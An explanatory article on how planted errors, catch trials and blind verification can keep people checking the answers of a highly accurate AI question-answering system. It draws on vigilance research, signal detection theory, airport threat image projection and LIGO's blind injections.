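# Planted errors, catch trials and blind verification: keeping the readers of a reliable AI answering system vigilant

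## Why do people stop checking a system that is almost always right?

Planted errors, catch trials and blind verification are methods for keeping people alert while they check work that is nearly always correct. A planted error is a false item that the organisers mix in with real ones to see whether anyone catches it. Experimental psychologists call a test item of this kind, with a known correct response, a catch trial. In blind verification, the checker does not know the answer or verdict already given. Most experience with these methods comes from airport security, medical screening and forensic laboratories. They could also be used with artificial intelligence, because people who get good answers from a machine for long enough tend to stop checking them.

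The simplest case is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. A wrong answer from an oracle can therefore do harm only through a reader, the person who receives it and decides whether to rely on it. Some organisations also appoint a verifier, which may be a person or a system, to check answers before anyone uses them.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 answers a year from an oracle, and 10 of them are wrong. Over 250 working days, that is 40 answers a day and one wrong answer about every five weeks. Someone who read every answer would have roughly a 45% chance of seeing no errors in the first month. Scrutiny declines in an office like this for three separate reasons: checking rarely turns up an error, attention fades over long periods of checking, and people miss rare errors even when they are looking for them.

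### Checking rarely pays

A check is worth making when

error rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

The office's oracle gets about one answer in 1,000 wrong. A five-minute check that catches every error would therefore save time only if an undetected error took more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, to fix. Checking 10,000 answers would take one person nearly five months of full-time work and find about ten errors.

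Checks sometimes miss errors, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent, steeply at first and then more slowly. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time it takes to repair it, and c the time lost if it escapes. If the error rate is q, the first minute of checking has about a q/κ chance of finding an error, and each find saves c − R. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600 (ten hours to unwind a mistake), so the threshold is about 0.85%. The office's oracle errs at less than an eighth of that rate, so with those values its answers are not worth checking at all.

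A reader who has stopped checking may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the effort. But that judgment can go wrong in several ways. The reader does the checking, while somebody else, often a client or another department, bears the consequences of an error. Also, nobody knows the error rate until many answers have been checked. To claim with 95% confidence that an oracle errs no more than once in a thousand answers, the office would need about 3,000 checked answers in a row without an error. An oracle that errs at exactly that rate would produce such a run only one time in twenty.

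The inequality also uses averages, and errors may cluster. If all ten of the office's errors fall among 100 questions on tax law, the error rate there is 10%, nearly twelve times Lijo's threshold. A reader who goes by the oracle's accuracy record, meaning how often its past answers proved right, sees 99.9% and does not check. In Lijo's model, each unchecked tax answer then leads to an average of 60 minutes of later damage. Checking each answer for about 12 minutes would have reduced the average total, including checking time and remaining damage, to about 18 minutes. This is earned over-trust, which is reliance that grew from a good record and now exceeds what is safe for the next answer.

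Lijo tested how a misleading record affected an AI reviewer, not people. When the reviewer was given an error rate one tenth of the true one, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### Attention fades over a long stretch of checking

Even when checking is worthwhile, people cannot keep it up indefinitely. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on operators in automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) drew on Mackworth's (1950) vigilance experiments to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic countermeasure was to require operators to keep a written log, but Bainbridge doubted its value because "people can write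 down numbers without noticing what they are." Requiring readers to tick a box confirming that they checked an answer seems open to the same objection.

This limit matters more for some people in the office than for others. A verifier who goes through oracle answers all afternoon is in much the same position as the plant operator, but someone who consults the oracle a few times a day between other jobs mostly is not.

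That second person may stop checking anyway. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, distinguishes the loss of attention with time on task from the complacency that highly reliable automation produces. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. A break can help a tired verifier, but it doesn't give them a reason to doubt a system they have never seen fail.

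### People miss rare errors even when they look

The third cause is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It affects even people who are rested, motivated and examining the material.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic had visible signs of disease, since all six laboratory readers found seven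 of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

To say what changed, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell errors from correct answers from how ready that person is to flag one. The hit rate, H, is the share of real errors that the person flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers that the person wrongly flags. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery, gives the two standard formulas:

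d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence a person requires before flagging an answer, so a higher value means fewer flags. Here is how three hypothetical readers would do on the office's 10,000 answers.

| Reader | d′ | c | H | F | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct answers flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
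| Flags readily | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 1,585 |
| Flags reluctantly | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 227 |
| Flags reluctantly, with better evidence | 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 2.3% | 8.4 | 227 |

For the reluctant reader, z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.023) ≈ −2, so d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½(0 − 2) = 1. This reader misses half the errors. Someone might understandably settle there, because a reader who flags readily is wrong in 1,585 of 1,593 flags, and colleagues would soon stop listening.

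Applied to the mammography figures, the same formulas give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists became more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. The formulas also give a lower sensitivity in the clinic, 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. These estimates are rough because they use rates pooled over many readers, and the clinic and laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers.

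A much larger body of evidence points to the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (July 2026), pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition with rare targets (1–30% of items) to one with targets in about half the items. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (Hedges' g = −1.80; the sign is negative because the calculation subtracts the rare condition from the common one). Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

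The estimate of −1.80 probably overstates the effect. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results stay unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between study designs are the likelier explanation. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the publications reported too little data. The direction of the effect is much harder to doubt, because they expect a future study's result to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, which is entirely below zero.

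In most of these experiments, targets appeared in 2–5% of items, whereas the office's oracle makes one error in a thousand answers. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At a 27% detection rate, the office would catch about three of its ten errors. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because the players were not professionals and the frequencies are for each kind of item, not for contraband as a whole.

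*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also reports the effect among people who label data for AI systems, which is closer to office work. Pooling several people's judgments lowered the miss rate in most conditions. It did not help in one condition where targets made up 10% of items, because the individual labellers were already missing more than half of the targets.

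These findings may not fully apply to reading text. A tumour or a knife is visible in the image, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, so the reader may have to consult another source. Judging answers one at a time is also closer to classification than to search. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite, counting more things as members of a category as its true members became rarer. It seems reasonable to expect readers of a very accurate oracle to grow reluctant to flag errors, but the size of the effect in text is unknown.

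A remedy's effect depends on whether it changes readers' criterion or their sensitivity. A measure that only makes people readier to flag moves them from the table's second row to its first. The office then catches 3.4 more errors a year but gets about 1,360 more false alarms, or 400 for each extra error caught, and somebody has to look into every one. That may be justified where a missed error could be disastrous. A measure that raises sensitivity, for instance by giving readers better evidence, lets the office catch the same number of extra errors without adding false alarms.

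Sensitivity may also decline over years, which these experiments were not designed to detect. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose skills and knowledge they do not use, so someone who only watches an automated process for long enough becomes a beginner again. A reader who has not worked out a tax question in three years is probably worse at spotting a wrong answer to one, however willing they are to flag errors.

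### Complacency and automation bias

Automation researchers use two terms for the resulting behaviour. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. A complacent reader does not open the source document, while a reader with automation bias may follow the oracle even with the document open and a figure in it that contradicts the oracle's answer.

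*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed a single explanation for both based on attention. The review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as happens in most offices. On the definition used here, though, a reader who checks little is not necessarily complacent. When errors are as rare and as minor as in Lijo's worked case, the stakes don't warrant any checking.

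Bainbridge had already described complacency in 1983, without using the word, when she wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She also described a problem that more vigilance would not solve. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If an oracle knows more than its readers, they may have little to judge it by except whether an answer sounds acceptable.

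*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. It describes approval fatigue, in which users keep approving requests without paying close attention to them, and argues that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. It is a position paper based on other people's studies. An oracle doesn't ask for approval, but its readers make a similar small decision each time they accept an answer.

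### How often people check AI answers now

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, though only 13% said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Respondents to another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), reported double-checking to a moderate degree, and 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

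Some of the people who had stopped checking gave reasons that match the cost-of-checking inequality. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents hardly ever checked "because it's usually pretty accurate." Another used AI to be quick and called checking "an extra step." Others checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. A further 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, so they would miss errors that seemed plausible.

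People seem to check AI answers less than they say they do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded users hovering over or clicking the references in AI answers less than 25% of the time on every platform. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. The hovering and clicking rates understate checking somewhat, because people can check an answer without interacting with its references. But those other checks are not always independent. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot highly either did not check its answers or asked the same chatbot to confirm them.

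None of these studies involved a system as accurate as the office's oracle. In the 2025 survey, 70% of respondents believed generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and many checked for that reason. With a system that errs once in a thousand answers, they would see far fewer mistakes to remind them to check.

Four remedies address different parts of the problem. Planting known errors among the answers gives readers something to find and shows the organisers who finds it, though Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would lead operators to distrust it. Hiding the system's accuracy record gives readers less reason to stop checking. In independent re-derivation, someone works out an answer from the original question and evidence without seeing the system's answer, so an error shows up as a disagreement between the two. Rotating the verifiers replaces people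 who have grown tired or used to finding nothing.

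## How is a planted-error scheme meant to work, and how many errors does it need?

The idea of planting errors is older than airport screening. *One year later*, a study of baggage screeners by Schwaninger and Wales, cites the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Airports later made the practice routine. In 1990 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of aviation security. The FAA's response included threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), an FAA adviser said that the concept was about ten years old but that PCs had only recently become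 powerful enough to run it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FAA began installing TIP in late 1999.

### Four expected effects

Supporters of planted errors expect them to make errors less rare, give readers feedback, expose careless approval and measure performance.

Planting errors makes them less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Fobes and McAnulty (1995) argue that this effect can reinforce itself in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, the FAA's plan for testing TIP at Los Angeles airport. Each bomb a screener misses makes bombs seem rarer still, so the screener needs even stronger evidence before reporting one. Regular planted images should stop this from happening.

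Readers get very little feedback on their misses in real work. When they accept a wrong answer, usually nobody notices, or another department notices months later. The organisers of a planted-error scheme already know which answers they made wrong, so they can tell a reader about a miss within seconds. Fobes and McAnulty thought this immediate feedback essential. Their plan required screeners to become more sensitive, catching more bombs without raising more false alarms, and they expected practice on many kinds of threat, with immediate feedback, to achieve that.

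Careless approval is hard to detect because a reader who accepts every answer unread is right 99.9% of the time. If the organisers plant six errors a week and one reader handles all the answers, that reader meets five planted errors in about four working days. Someone who catches half of all errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are a strong sign that the reader isn't checking. Five real errors would take about six months to appear, and the office might never learn of them.

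Planted errors also produce a score for each reader. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, write that the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who oversee AI agents be given a break, a different task or retraining after they miss a planted error. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. The score may also become less informative once people aim for it (Goodhart's law).

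### From a true answer to a planted error and back

Someone other than the oracle, such as a subject expert or a different AI system, should write the planted errors. If the oracle wrote them, it could distinguish the tests from its ordinary answers. It also couldn't deliberately plant the kinds of error it can't detect, which are the ones its readers most need to catch. A second person should then confirm that the original answer is right and the altered one wrong, because otherwise a reader may be marked down for accepting a correct answer. If writing and confirming each error takes half an hour, 300 errors would take about 150 hours, or nearly a month of one person's work.

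The simplest method is to change one thing in a confirmed answer, such as a figure, a date, a "not" or the exception to a rule. The change should matter to whoever uses the answer, and it should resemble the oracle's real mistakes. It also has to leave no trace of editing, because a reader who learns to spot clumsy edits will catch planted errors without getting any better at catching real ones. Airports have found this difficult. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate TIP images, and 34% had a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 8% when the software put the weapon in a bag and 65% when it put the weapon among loose items in a tray. Typical giveaways were a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, float at an odd angle or have a pale halo. The equivalent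 in text might be a sentence in a different style, or a changed figure that no longer matches a total two lines below.

Organisers also have to choose which errors to plant. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. At least 600 images in each library showed bombs, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The office could likewise plant more of the errors that would harm it most. It would probably have to replace them faster, because a reader can remember a false sentence and mention it to a colleague.

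Organisers can plant an error by altering a real item or adding an invented one. TIP software can project a weapon onto the image of a real bag, or insert a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. Similarly, the office could alter an answer on its way to a reader, or add an invented question and answer to a queue. Invented items suit a verifier who works through other people's questions, and organisers can inspect them in advance. Someone who consults the oracle directly would notice a question they had never asked, so only alteration works for them, although it briefly withholds a true answer they want.

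In both cases, readers should not be able to predict the next planted error. The FAA testers planned to mark the position of each planted weapon on a three-by-three grid and look for patterns. The office would need to vary the day, the subject and the error's place within the answer.

A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button. If the weapon is planted, the system confirms this and removes it from the screen, and the screener examines the bag again, since it may also contain a real weapon. If the system finds no planted image, staff search the bag. In the version that Route Fifty described, when a screener missed a planted weapon, the system stopped the conveyor belt and displayed an instruction to search the bag.

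The office could copy most of this by making readers choose "accept" or "flag" before they can use an answer. The software would record the reader, the choice, the time taken and the kind of error, and then show the reader whether the answer contained a planted error. If it did, the software would replace it with the true answer, which the reader would also check. The log should include flags on real answers and the result of each investigation. The device in the Los Angeles test recorded neither false alarms nor the total number of bags, so nobody could calculate d′ or c from its data. The testers planned a separate computer test for that purpose, using 200 images, 25 of which contained bombs.

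Withdrawing a planted error works only if nobody can act on the answer before the reader has chosen. This is already the case when a verifier approves answers for release. But a reader who glances at the screen while talking to a client may pass the error on before choosing, and software can't undo that. Leaving such readers out of the scheme seems safer than relying on correcting them afterwards.

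### How many planted errors?

Suppose the office wants errors to make up 3% of the answers its readers see, up from 0.1%. If the organisers add n planted errors to the 10,000 real answers, then

(10 + n) / (10,000 + n) = 0.03

which gives n ≈ 299, or about six a week. Altering answers already on their way to readers would take 290, because the total would stay at 10,000.

Signal detection theory predicts how an ideal observer would respond. This is an imaginary reader who knows how common errors are and sets the criterion that gives the best results on average. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal observer flags an answer when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Let p be the share of errors, and let β be how many times likelier the evidence must be if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Then

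ln β = ln((1 − p)/p)

c = ln β / d′

For a reader with d′ = 2, an error rate of 0.1% gives ln β = ln 999 ≈ 6.91 and c ≈ 3.45. At 3%, ln β = ln 32.3 ≈ 3.48 and c ≈ 1.74. Rearranging the earlier formulas for d′ and c gives the hit and false alarm rates:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion. When c is 1.74, H = Φ(−0.74) ≈ 23% and F = Φ(−2.74) ≈ 0.31%. The table applies the same steps to other doses.

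| Share of errors | Planted errors a year | c | Real errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 9,990 | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 3.45 | 0.07 | about 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 91 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 5 | 82 |
| 3% | 299 | 1.74 | 2.3 | 31 | 230 |
| 4% | 406 | 1.59 | 2.8 | 48 | 293 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1.10 | 4.6 | 179 | 593 |
| 50% | 9,980 | 0 | 8.4 | 1,585 | 1,584 |

Without planted errors, the ideal observer flags almost nothing and catches one real error about every 14 years. With 299 planted errors, it catches 2.3 real errors a year and raises about 31 false alarms. To catch 8.4 of the ten real errors, it would need almost as many planted errors as real answers.

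This is an illustration, and people shift their criterion much less than the ideal observer does. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists' criterion was 0.44 higher when cancers made up 1% of cases than when they made up half. An ideal observer with similar sensitivity and equal payoffs would have raised it by about 3. If a reader in the office starts at c = 1, catching five of the ten errors, and makes the same fraction of the ideal shift, about a seventh, when the organisers plant 299, the criterion falls to 0.75. The reader then catches about one more real error a year and raises about 170 more false alarms. In the table, there are only about 14 more false alarms for each extra error caught, so planting is much less worthwhile for this more realistic reader. It could still be worthwhile if feedback also raised the reader's sensitivity.

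Airports use similar rates. Buser and colleagues give a usual range of 1–4% of bags, and the airport they studied aimed for 2.9%. For the office, a range of 1–4% means 91 to 406 planted errors a year. The FAA's Los Angeles plan instead set a number per shift, 2 to 24 planted images for each screener, who would spend roughly four 20-minute turns at the X-ray machine. A rate of 3% is still low by laboratory standards, near the bottom of the 1–30% range in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues.

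The variety of planted errors matters as well. In the phone game described earlier, detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared. If the same is true of text, spreading 299 planted errors evenly over 30 kinds of mistake would put each kind in about 0.1% of answers, the same rate the office started with. Concentrating the errors on a few serious kinds would make readers more familiar with those but leave them unprepared for the rest.

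A handful of planted errors per reader is enough to expose someone who approves everything, but a fair individual score takes many more. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's hit rate became reasonably reliable after about 100 planted images. If 20 readers share the work equally, 299 planted errors a year give each of them about 15. Giving each reader 100 would take 2,000 and raise the share of errors to about 17%. Airports avoid this trade-off because they handle so many bags. The 728 screeners in the study responded to about 1.2 million planted images in four years, or roughly 1,650 each.

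### When withdrawal fails

A planted-error scheme puts far more errors into the office than the oracle does. At the 3% dose, the ideal observer misses 230 planted errors a year and catches about 2.2 more real ones than before. If the organisers fail to withdraw one in a hundred of the missed errors, 2.3 escape and cancel the benefit. The more realistic reader misses about 120 and catches one more real error, so about the same failure rate would cancel its benefit. Organisers could reduce the danger by planting milder mistakes, but these would be poorer practice for catching serious ones.

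The opposite failure can occur when somebody catches a planted error and the system does not identify it as planted. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive device on the X-ray screen. Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software normally displayed "This is a test" after a brief delay, but this time it did not. Screeners searched the bags on the belt for a device that didn't exist. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours and the scare affected at least 120 flights. The head of the Transportation Security Administration apologised for the delays but said he was pleased with how the screeners had performed.

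Officials had worried about such confusion before. GAO reported in 2003 that TIP had been shut down immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because of concern that screeners would mistake planted images for real threats, causing delays and panic. Two years later the TSA was still working to restore it fully. A false alarm in an office would do less damage, but staff could still waste days tracing clients who had supposedly received bad advice. The office should keep a list of planted errors outside the software that inserts them, and somebody should always be available to check it.

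### What to tell the readers

Organisers can tell readers that some answers contain planted errors without saying which ones, as airports do with planted images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the screeners knew that TIP monitored their performance. The FAA's Los Angeles plan went further and trained all the terminal's screening staff to deal with planted images, including people outside the trial, in case an image reached them by accident. The FAA was less open about the separate computer test. Its script had testers say that the test measured how well X-ray machines worked, when the plan was to measure the screeners.

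Full secrecy would show more natural behaviour, since nobody could prepare for the test. But it rules out immediate feedback, because the first message about a planted error would reveal the scheme. Readers would also think the oracle was wrong about 3% of the time, thirty times the true rate, and might go back to a less accurate source. Bainbridge's warning that an artificially high failure rate causes distrust applies most strongly here. Readers who found out about the scheme might also stop trusting the organisers.

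Openness can weaken readers' motive to catch errors. At the 3% dose, 299 of the 309 errors are planted, so a reader who finds one can be 97% sure that it is only a test. The reader may also reason that missing a planted error does no harm, since the organisers will withdraw it. An ideal observer who cared only about real harm would ignore the planted errors and keep its criterion at 3.45. The calculation above therefore assumes that readers mind missing a planted error as much as a real one. Immediate feedback and a recorded score both give them some reason to, but a score brings back the surveillance problems that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Readers also need a firm rule to flag every suspected error, however sure they are that it is a test.

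### LIGO's blind injection

Physicists ran a much more secretive scheme in 2010. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, and Virgo, an observatory in Italy, search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. At the time, nobody had detected one directly. A false discovery would have been a serious embarrassment, so the two collaborations tested themselves with fake signals called blind injections.

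The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes such a scheme. The analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly insert fake signals, or none, and put a record of what they had done in an envelope. The analysts would open it only after finishing their searches. They therefore knew that any signal might be fake, but not whether their colleagues had inserted any.

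On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. The scientists on duty treated it as real and alerted partner telescopes, which photographed the part of the sky it seemed to come from. The teams then spent months looking for another explanation. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the teams found no instrumental or environmental cause and calculated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years. An independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce a first detection. On 14 March 2011, with a paper written and approved, they opened the envelope in front of about 300 people and learned that the signal was fake. They removed it from the data, and the published search reported no gravitational waves.

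The planned reveal came late enough to test every step before publication, but early enough to prevent the publication of a false discovery. In an earlier exercise, the reveal came too early. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the fake signal fell in a period of seismic disturbance, which the analysis automatically excluded. The organisers revealed the details before the analysts had searched the excluded data for strong candidates, so the exercise did not test that step blind.

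The 2010 organisers also made mistakes. Their software used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error at one detector, so the analysts mistook a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes and placed them in the wrong part of the sky. Once the teams allowed for these bugs, the analysis gave the right values. If an office made a similar mistake when planting errors, a careful reader could be wrongly blamed.

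Secrecy helped the scientists' judgment but wore them out. The presenter of LIGO (2017), a set of slides, argues that the possibility of a fake gave every scientist a reason to doubt whatever they already believed. A participant in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* remembers working harder than ever before without knowing whether it was all a joke. Few offices could ask staff to work like that for a routine answer. A single fake signal tests whether an organisation's whole procedure works, but it can't make targets less rare or show what share of them people catch. The office could test its own procedure this way by letting an occasional planted error pass from the reader to later checkers and withdrawing it just before release.

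When LIGO's first real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, at least one scientist took it for a test. In LIGO's *New Territory*, the scientist recalls immediately concluding that somebody had inserted a signal without marking it. When the obvious suspect denied it, the scientist assumed that the blind injection team had acted without warning. That suspicion could have delayed work on a real discovery, but according to a LIGO report on the event, the collaboration established shortly afterwards that the signal was not an intended injection, blind or otherwise.

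## Do planted targets help people find more real ones?

In most laboratory tests, planted targets help people find more real ones, but people also raise more false alarms. It is less clear that people get better at telling real targets from harmless items. The methods that worked best used far more planted targets than airports do. The people in these experiments searched images or watched displays rather than reading text.

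### Artificial signals for watchkeepers

Psychologists first tested planted targets in watchkeeping, where someone monitors a display for a long time to catch a faint or brief signal. Around 1960, Garvey, Taylor and Newlin, then Baker, then Wilkinson added artificial signals to these tasks. In many such experiments, people detected more signals when artificial ones were present.

A higher detection rate doesn't show why people improved. Artificial signals make signals more common, which may simply make watchkeepers more willing to report one. Consistent with this explanation, when experimenters in another vigilance study raised the share of signals partway through a session, observers became less reluctant to report them, and their performance declined less over the session.

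Artificial signals also allow feedback, which real watchkeeping rarely provides. Diaz and Hancock write in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that feedback is known to improve vigilance, but that nobody is sure whether it works by informing people or by motivating them. If it informs them, readers learn from each planted error what a wrong answer looks like, so a poor imitation of a real error teaches them the wrong thing. Resemblance to real errors matters less if feedback works by motivating readers.

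There is some evidence that motivation plays a part. Jane Mackworth found in 1964 that even false feedback produced better performance than none (described in Wolfe, 2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*). In a later experiment, when searchers in one group correctly reported no target, Schwark and colleagues told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. The group then found more real targets, but also raised more false alarms (described in Peltier and Becker, 2017, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*).

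An office could hardly use this method, because it would have to lie to readers about answers they need to rely on. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the office tells readers they missed an error only when they did.

### Bursts of frequent targets

*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, reports the best-known attempt to counter the low-prevalence effect. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

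The 2007 paper reports tests of seven remedies. Peltier and Becker say these included having two people search together, making people respond more slowly, and putting several targets in one image. They say only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched X-ray images of luggage. They trained on 300 images, half of which contained a target, then searched 1,000 images without feedback, only 2% of which contained a target. Among these the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, with targets in half of them and feedback on every response. Participants then did equally well on the rare targets and the frequent ones. However, their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. The bursts had lowered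 their criterion for reporting a target, so they also raised more false alarms.

Participants could presumably tell when they were in a burst, because only the bursts came with feedback. That suggests an office could run bursts as separate practice sets, without planting errors in its live answers. Nobody would then need to withdraw planted errors, and none could reach a client.

The practice would mostly take up readers' time. At the 2007 ratio of 40 practice items to 100 real ones, the office would need 4,000 practice answers for its 10,000 real answers a year. At five minutes each, readers would spend about 333 hours on them, or two months of one person's work. Writing them would take less time. If 20 readers shared the real answers equally, each would need 200 practice answers, 100 of them wrong, and all 20 could use the same set as long as they didn't discuss it. Organisers would therefore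 have to write about 100 errors, a third of the number needed to raise the share of errors in live answers to 3%.

Bursts have also worked with professionals. In a 2011 study, Evans and other colleagues tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. The cytologists in Boston missed 17% of abnormal images when these were common and 30% when they were rare. A group in South Wales, who saw different images, missed 27% and 42%. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues published a similar study of newly trained airport screeners. Chen and Howe report that bursts lowered the criterion in both studies, and that it stayed lower for the rare-target images that followed. Sensitivity also rose, unlike in 2007.

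Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, thought there was some evidence that bursts would be useful at airports but had not had a chance to try them in radiology.

### Decoys have to resemble the rare target

The 2007 experiments also tested whether a frequent target of one kind helps people find a rare target of another. Chen and Howe report that it did when both belonged to the same category. People looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. This account is hard to reconcile with Peltier and Becker's, in which only the bursts helped, so it is less certain that similar decoys help than that dissimilar ones don't.

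*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) reports a related pattern in a task closer to watchkeeping. People watched an array of coloured discs that changed gradually, and pressed a key when one turned a target colour. When there were two target colours, people missed the rarer one more often and responded to it more slowly. In another experiment, people searched more efficiently for the more frequent colour, which suggests that this colour drew their attention.

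Chan and Chan compared a rare target with a common one, not the same rare target before and after the common one was introduced, so these results don't show that planting one kind of error would make readers worse at finding the others. They support only the weaker conclusion that practice on wrong dates may leave a reader no better at noticing a missing exception.

Categories are also hard to define in text. Tools share a purpose and often a shape, whereas a wrong figure and a misread question have little in common except that both make an answer false. A missing exception leaves nothing on the page to recognise. If the oracle makes all three kinds of mistake, planting all three would be safer than hoping readers will generalise from one.

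### How long does the effect last?

Chen and Howe write that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. An experiment Wolfe and Van Wert published in 2010 points to a similar figure. As Wolfe describes it, the share of targets changed smoothly over 1,000 trials, and people's criterion followed with a delay, as if they judged how common targets were from the last two or three dozen trials.

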